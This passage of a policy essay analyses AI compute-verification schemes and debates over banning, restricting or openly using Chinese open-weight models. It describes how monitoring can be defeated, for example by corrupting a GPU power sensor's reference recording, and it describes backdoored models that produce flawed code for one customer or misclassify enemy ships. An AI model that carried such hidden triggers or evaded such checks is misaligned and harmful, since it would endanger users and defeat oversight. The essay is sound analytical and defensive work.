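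Baker and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme. A state would declare what its large data centers had done, and inspectors would check that the declaration was true and that nothing was missing from it. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it has six layers:

- Security features built into the chips would record what they ran.
- Network taps, which both sides had examined, would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
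- Sensors such as power meters would show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on other machines and check whether it accounted for the total.
- Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying would provide the other three layers.

Each of the six layers could in principle verify compliance by itself. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But a state might defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower program by limiting its secret project to a few loyal employees.

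*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one of these sensors, a coil around a GPU's power cable that recorded the current while the GPU was idle, answering prompts or training a model. Software trained on the readings from permitted work flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated secret training with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate a single GPU would produce about a thousand false alarms a year.

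The system failed when the operator corrupted the reference recording. If the GPU was secretly training while the software learned what permitted work looked like, the software could later miss hidden training. Warhead inspectors call this the initialization problem. However good the instrument is, someone has to confirm that the first object is what its owner says it is.

Inspectors also have to find the chips that a state doesn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that this part of verification would fail first. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had traced only 15 percent to specific facilities. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.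 If developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips, there will be more places to hide the chips they need. A customer such as the Danish ministry has an easier task, because it only needs to know about the machines that handle its own documents.

Two other ideas resemble the information barrier more closely. One is hardware that rivals build or examine together. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and reports what the chip is doing. An enclosure around both destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The British and Norwegian experience supports joint design, because it lets both sides agree in advance on every part and line of code. The other is confidential evaluation, an audit that runs inside a trusted execution environment and reveals only the score.

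| Scheme | Readiness, in the authors' estimate | What the parties still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying (Baker and colleagues) | Some assurance with little preparation, but how much is unclear | That people who know of a violation will reveal it |
| Network taps and power sensors (Baker and colleagues) | Cheats could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress | The devices, the reference recordings, and the machines that rerun the work |
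| Secure processor beside each chip (Scher and Thiergart) | Under two years to design and test one version | The enclosure, and whoever made and installed it |
| Metering built into new chips (Ansari) | Six to eight years or more, including deployment | The chip maker |
| Confidential evaluation (Scher and Thiergart) | Basic versions soon, but existing chips may not withstand a state | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the quality of the test |

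The two-year estimate dates from November 2024, and two years later related devices were still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, which builds such hardware, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recalculated answers on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes its findings, including the failures.

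Timing matters because chip-based schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration could weaken by about 2032, or by about 2036 on a more hopeful view. An eight-year program started now would finish between those dates.

If the instruments aren't ready, inspectors can verify a blunter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off any AI chips whose use they couldn't verify well enough, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. For customers, the equivalent is to go without the model.

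### Rules about computing don't cover hidden behavior

Nearly all of these schemes check what computers did. Amodo's examples of claims to verify are that certain chips run only finished models, that a model is the one that passed its tests, and that training follows the agreed code and data. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a debate among researchers over whether to first develop checks that no training is taking place or checks that training stays within a limit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents its proofs of which model gave an answer as another tool for checking limits on AI development.

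These claims are hard to verify, but they are precise. Inspectors can count operations, compare hashes and rerun a calculation. A model with a secret loyalty to its maker's government could still pass all these checks, because it can be trained without extra chips, undeclared data centers or forbidden code.

Some schemes do include tests of the model itself. Baker and colleagues would let states verify that a model scored below an agreed level on a test of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. They acknowledge that it takes a separate analysis to show that such a rule addresses the danger. Testers know what to ask about weapons knowledge, but auditors searching for planted behavior have mostly failed when they didn't know what they were looking for, and working in a secure room doesn't help them decide what to ask.

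So a successful treaty between Washington and Beijing might do little for the Danish ministry, because it could slow a dangerous race without showing whether either country's models summarize a brief honestly. The ministry might still benefit from the verification equipment, since a network tap or tamper-proof enclosure that satisfied both American and Chinese engineers would be a better root of trust than anything the ministry can buy today.

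### Does verification build trust or depend on it?

One view is that states accept inspection only when they already trust each other to some extent. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending it. The two countries still had the inspection methods but no longer had the political agreement behind them. Similarly, American officials rejected TikTok's Project Texas partly because they didn't trust the people who would have to carry it out.

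Recent diplomacy on AI further supports this view. Beijing announced that the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi had led to new government talks on AI, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

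The opposite view is that verification can start small and build trust over time. From 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted uranium from its weapons into fuel for American power stations, and the United States monitored the work. Baker and colleagues add that a severe scare can bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in a US-China dialogue already fear a similar scare. They warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

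The record fits the gradual view better. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles without believing each other's promises, so trust in the other side's honesty can't be a precondition. The large qualification is that both had to want the agreement to last. Better instruments can't create that desire, but they can make an agreement safer and less burdensome for governments that already have it.

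Joint research is one way to start before governments have decided. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, proposes that the two countries develop verification methods together, beginning by turning broad goals into checkable claims. Britain and Norway started in much the same way and avoided exchanging any secrets by working with an invented treaty between two invented countries.

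*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a different trial, in which the United States would use location checks and inspections to enforce its own export rules and learn which methods work. This could start sooner because it doesn't need a treaty. But only the United States would be doing the checking, so the trial would test the equipment but not whether Washington would let Chinese inspectors into an American data center.

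## Should incomplete assurance lead to a ban, restricted use or open use?

Rivals may need years to build verification equipment they both accept, but governments and companies are choosing AI models now. Their evidence can often show who receives a prompt, but not that a model is free of planted behavior. When Britain's inspectors could give only "limited assurance" about Huawei, the government at first restricted the company's equipment instead of banning it. American politicians have the same kind of evidence about Chinese AI models and now disagree about how to treat them.

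### The case for exclusion

In a July 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called for a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by government agencies and their contractors. He wrote that the models could contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", Semafor reported.

The research on planted behavior supports Cotton's premise, but it applies to American models too. He excludes only Chinese models because he distrusts the government behind them. That is reasonable for an American senator, but an audit can't establish whether a government is trustworthy.

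The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China relies more on history. Another House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread the same way among police departments, farmers and power companies before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove because renamed copies inside other products are difficult to trace.

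The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include a standard for model provenance, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

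More testing is still useful even though ordinary evaluations can miss dangerous behavior, because it can find common weaknesses. The ban would cover the uses where a missed weakness would do the most harm. Smalley's list doesn't include a ban on ordinary commercial use. In July, the chairmen had conceded that companies have practical reasons to choose these models, and they asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

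Some of the committees' public evidence is about other dangers. They cite a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the output of American ones. The accusation concerns how the companies built their models and doesn't show that the models work against their users. The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding banks to use DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using it.

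### Standards instead of a blanket ban

In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser, opposes a blanket ban even though he concedes that no certification can guarantee a model is clean. He cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. But he thinks a ban would be unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies of the weights and intermediaries can pass requests on to a Chinese service. A broad ban would also catch thousands of adapted models whose developers have no connection to Chinese intelligence.

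Fedasiuk would instead require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data. American cloud companies could offer only models that reach minimum scores on safety tests. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, hostile countries.

These rules deal with data collection much better than with planted behavior. A contractor could still run DeepSeek on its own server in Virginia, where a backdoor would work as well as in China. Fedasiuk suggests basing the minimum scores on tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks, but a model could refuse every malicious request in those tests and still write code with a hidden flaw for one chosen customer.

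*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by another former State Department official, proposes that the government start by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. The government would also write voluntary standards, which cloud companies would adopt and federal contracts would later include. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI. Labels showing a model's origin, which are close to what Fedasiuk wants, would mean little without such tests.

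The Commerce Department could then restrict models in one of two ways. It could name developers because of the government they answer to, as it did with Kaspersky, regardless of how well their products perform. Or it could restrict a category of technology, as it did with Chinese connected vehicles in January 2025, and use test results to decide which models and uses to cover.

The article wrongly lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure. Testers can measure how often a known attack works, but a "no backdoor found" certificate would mean only that the model had passed the tests they thought to run.

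Cloud companies do less testing than their customers might assume. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also from August, proposes that every model, American or Chinese, pass the same tests before it can be sold in the United States. China would have little ground for complaint, because it already screens models before developers can offer them to its public. This is the fairest of the proposals, but a model with an espionage backdoor could still pass, because the tests would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control.

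### The case for open use

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, 179 AI companies urged the Trump administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Their main argument was cost. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, nearly 200 startups told the administration they couldn't afford the leading American models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies argued in a public letter that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

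The second argument is better because it compares Chinese models with the realistic alternative. A bank that replaces a self-hosted Qwen model with a hosted American one can no longer examine the weights of the model it uses. Defenders sometimes also need models without a provider's restrictions. Uren notes that when Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in, the model's agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

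The companies have a financial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips for running them and the startups would pay more without them. The companies also don't answer Cotton's concern about government work, where an agency can afford to pay more for a provider it trusts.

A ban on the weights themselves would raise legal problems. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a ban was "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, and that it could raise free speech issues under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling would help the government less here because the justices relied on the danger of data collection, which a properly isolated model doesn't pose.

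Officials have also considered using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law exempts informational materials, and in 2020 judges relied partly on the exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

The government has much more freedom as a customer. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that federal agencies can refuse to buy a model, or prefer American ones, without stopping private companies from running published weights.

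### What American law forbids so far

Congress has passed one narrow ban, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The act gave the secretary of defense 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from the department's systems. Contractors can't use that AI to perform a defense contract. The secretary can waive the ban for research, security testing, counterterrorism or mission-critical work.

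The law treats other Chinese developers differently. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the secretary only had to *consider* excluding their models, and contractors must avoid those models only if he issues guidance. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, combines the two groups, which makes the ban look broader than it is. Unless the secretary issues that guidance, this section doesn't stop a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen on a defense contract, or DeepSeek on unrelated commercial work.

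Freshfields also notes that the act requires the department to write security standards for the AI it uses, covering poisoned data and tampering. The firm expects that contractors will have to certify that they comply with the ban, and that they could face fraud claims if they certify falsely.

Virginia, Texas and New York have state-level bans, according to Fedasiuk. CNBC reported in July 2026 that private companies could still legally use Chinese models.

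Most of the other federal measures are proposals, and the House committees' recommendations have no legal force. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep AI controlled by foreign adversaries out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. A narrower bill on federal employees' devices had not passed as of April 2026, according to Fedasiuk. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, was taking comments until August 3 on a draft rule for purchasing language models, according to Robles's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances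 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### How other governments have responded

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its sudden success in January 2025, but they restricted different things.

| Government | What it restricted | Fear that the measure addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Collection |
| Australia | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems | Mainly collection |
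| Taiwan | Use of DeepSeek by government agencies and critical infrastructure | Collection and possible sabotage |

Italy's privacy regulator issued an order about users' data after DeepSeek claimed that European law didn't apply to it. The order doesn't affect an Italian company that runs the weights on its own server. Taiwan went furthest, which makes sense because its government has the most reason to fear a Chinese attack. None of the three governments banned private citizens from downloading the model.

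Singapore's national AI program, by contrast, chose Qwen as the foundation for its own work, as Fedasiuk notes. A small country that can't afford to train a leading model from scratch may find that a model it can copy and adapt is more dependable than one it has to rent.

CEPA recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration cut off US allies' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and then restored it, which made the allies' fear of losing access more concrete. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected the episode to push other countries toward Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

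European governments can't easily ban American models because they have too few substitutes, so they are trying to create alternatives. The Atlantic Council describes a European Commission cybersecurity plan that combines stronger testing of models with the use of open-source models where appropriate. French senators want public bodies to buy from European suppliers. These measures would make an American cutoff less damaging, but an open-source model can contain planted behavior wherever it comes from.

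### What removal and exclusion cost

Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment shows how expensive a late decision can be. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, then had to approve about $3 billion more in December 2024 because carriers' costs far exceeded that amount. The total of about $5 billion is roughly 83 times the proposed annual CAISI testing budget.

Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a radio on a tower. The House chairmen say it can take months, as DoorDash estimated for one of its models. Smalley reports that the chairmen also expect removal to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if Chinese models become established. Both estimates could be right if the slow part is finding every renamed copy inside other companies' products. Origin records would help companies find those copies, so they are worth having even if nobody has decided on a ban. They would make a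 later ban much cheaper, and companies would also need them to respond if researchers found a backdoor in a popular model.

Excluding Chinese models now has an immediate financial cost. Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CEPA, so a startup that spends $1 million a year on K3 might pay about $2 million for the same amount of work on Sol. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". He has an interest in saying so, and a long transition period would reduce the harm, but some companies probably depend on the lower price.

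Even without a ban, users may lose access to Chinese models. Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese officials have reportedly discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. It opposes an American ban and wants the United States and its allies to build their own open-weight models on a large scale, which would reduce both dependence on Beijing and the losses from excluding Chinese models.

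### One model, three uses

Suppose a parliament's library, a bank and a navy are each considering the same Chinese open-weight model, which they would run on their own machines. For each of them, the model is worth using if

*added yearly chance of a serious failure × cost of that failure < yearly saving*

Only the added chance of failure counts, because the alternative model could fail too. If the bank would save $1 million a year and a planted flaw would cost it $200 million, the model must add less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of that failure to be worth using. No audit can establish such a figure for a backdoor, because an attacker decides when to use it. The user has much more control over the cost of a failure, because it chooses what the model does and who checks its work.

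The library wants summaries of public debates. The prompts contain no secrets, so the main danger is a hidden slant that misleads readers. Staff could compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals. If none is seriously misleading, the rate of serious errors on such texts is probably below 1 percent. Staff should test every language they use and check extra summaries on subjects such as Taiwan, because CAISI found that a Chinese model's slant can depend on the language. If the summaries pass these checks and each one links to the full debate, open use is reasonable. An undetected slant would do some harm, especially if many institutions used the same model, but anyone could expose it by comparing a summary with the original.

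The bank wants the model to write code, and an undetected flaw in that code could let thieves read customers' accounts or move their money. The bank can limit the damage by blocking the model's outside connections, scanning all its code for flaws and having a programmer review every change. It needs most of these checks for American models too. It should also keep its name and country out of the prompts, because the code tests of DeepSeek and Qwen found differences that depended on who the code was for. Leaving out those details wouldn't stop a trigger based on something else, such as the format of a payment file.

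If these checks work well on flaws that the bank's own testers planted, they are enough for internal tools and ordinary web pages. The bank should exclude the model from code for logins, encryption and payment approval, where one missed flaw could be very expensive. It should also record which code the model wrote, so it can find and replace that code if someone later discovers a trigger. Such records are also useful because, as Just Security points out, code written for a startup may end up with a defense contractor.

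The navy wants the model to sort radar contacts and identify hostile ships. A backdoor might make it classify one kind of hostile ship as a fishing boat. The model could pass every peacetime exercise and fail only when the enemy sent that kind of ship, and the crew might not survive to report the error. Cutting the server off from the internet wouldn't prevent this, because the trigger would arrive through the radar.

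A clean audit isn't enough for this use. The navy would need either proof of how the model behaves for every radar signal it could receive, which nobody can provide for a large language model, or a system in which independent sensors and trained officers catch any mistake the model makes. But officers have little time to check in battle, and the money saved on a cheaper model is trivial next to the cost of a ship. The navy should exclude the model from this use, though testing it in a laboratory would still be worthwhile.

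The Danish navy couldn't rule out a backdoor in an American model either. But Denmark already flies American F-35 fighters, so it has accepted a comparable dependence on an ally for its defense. It might reasonably accept this one too, but it should insist on having its own copy of the weights and keep a way of identifying ships that doesn't need the model.
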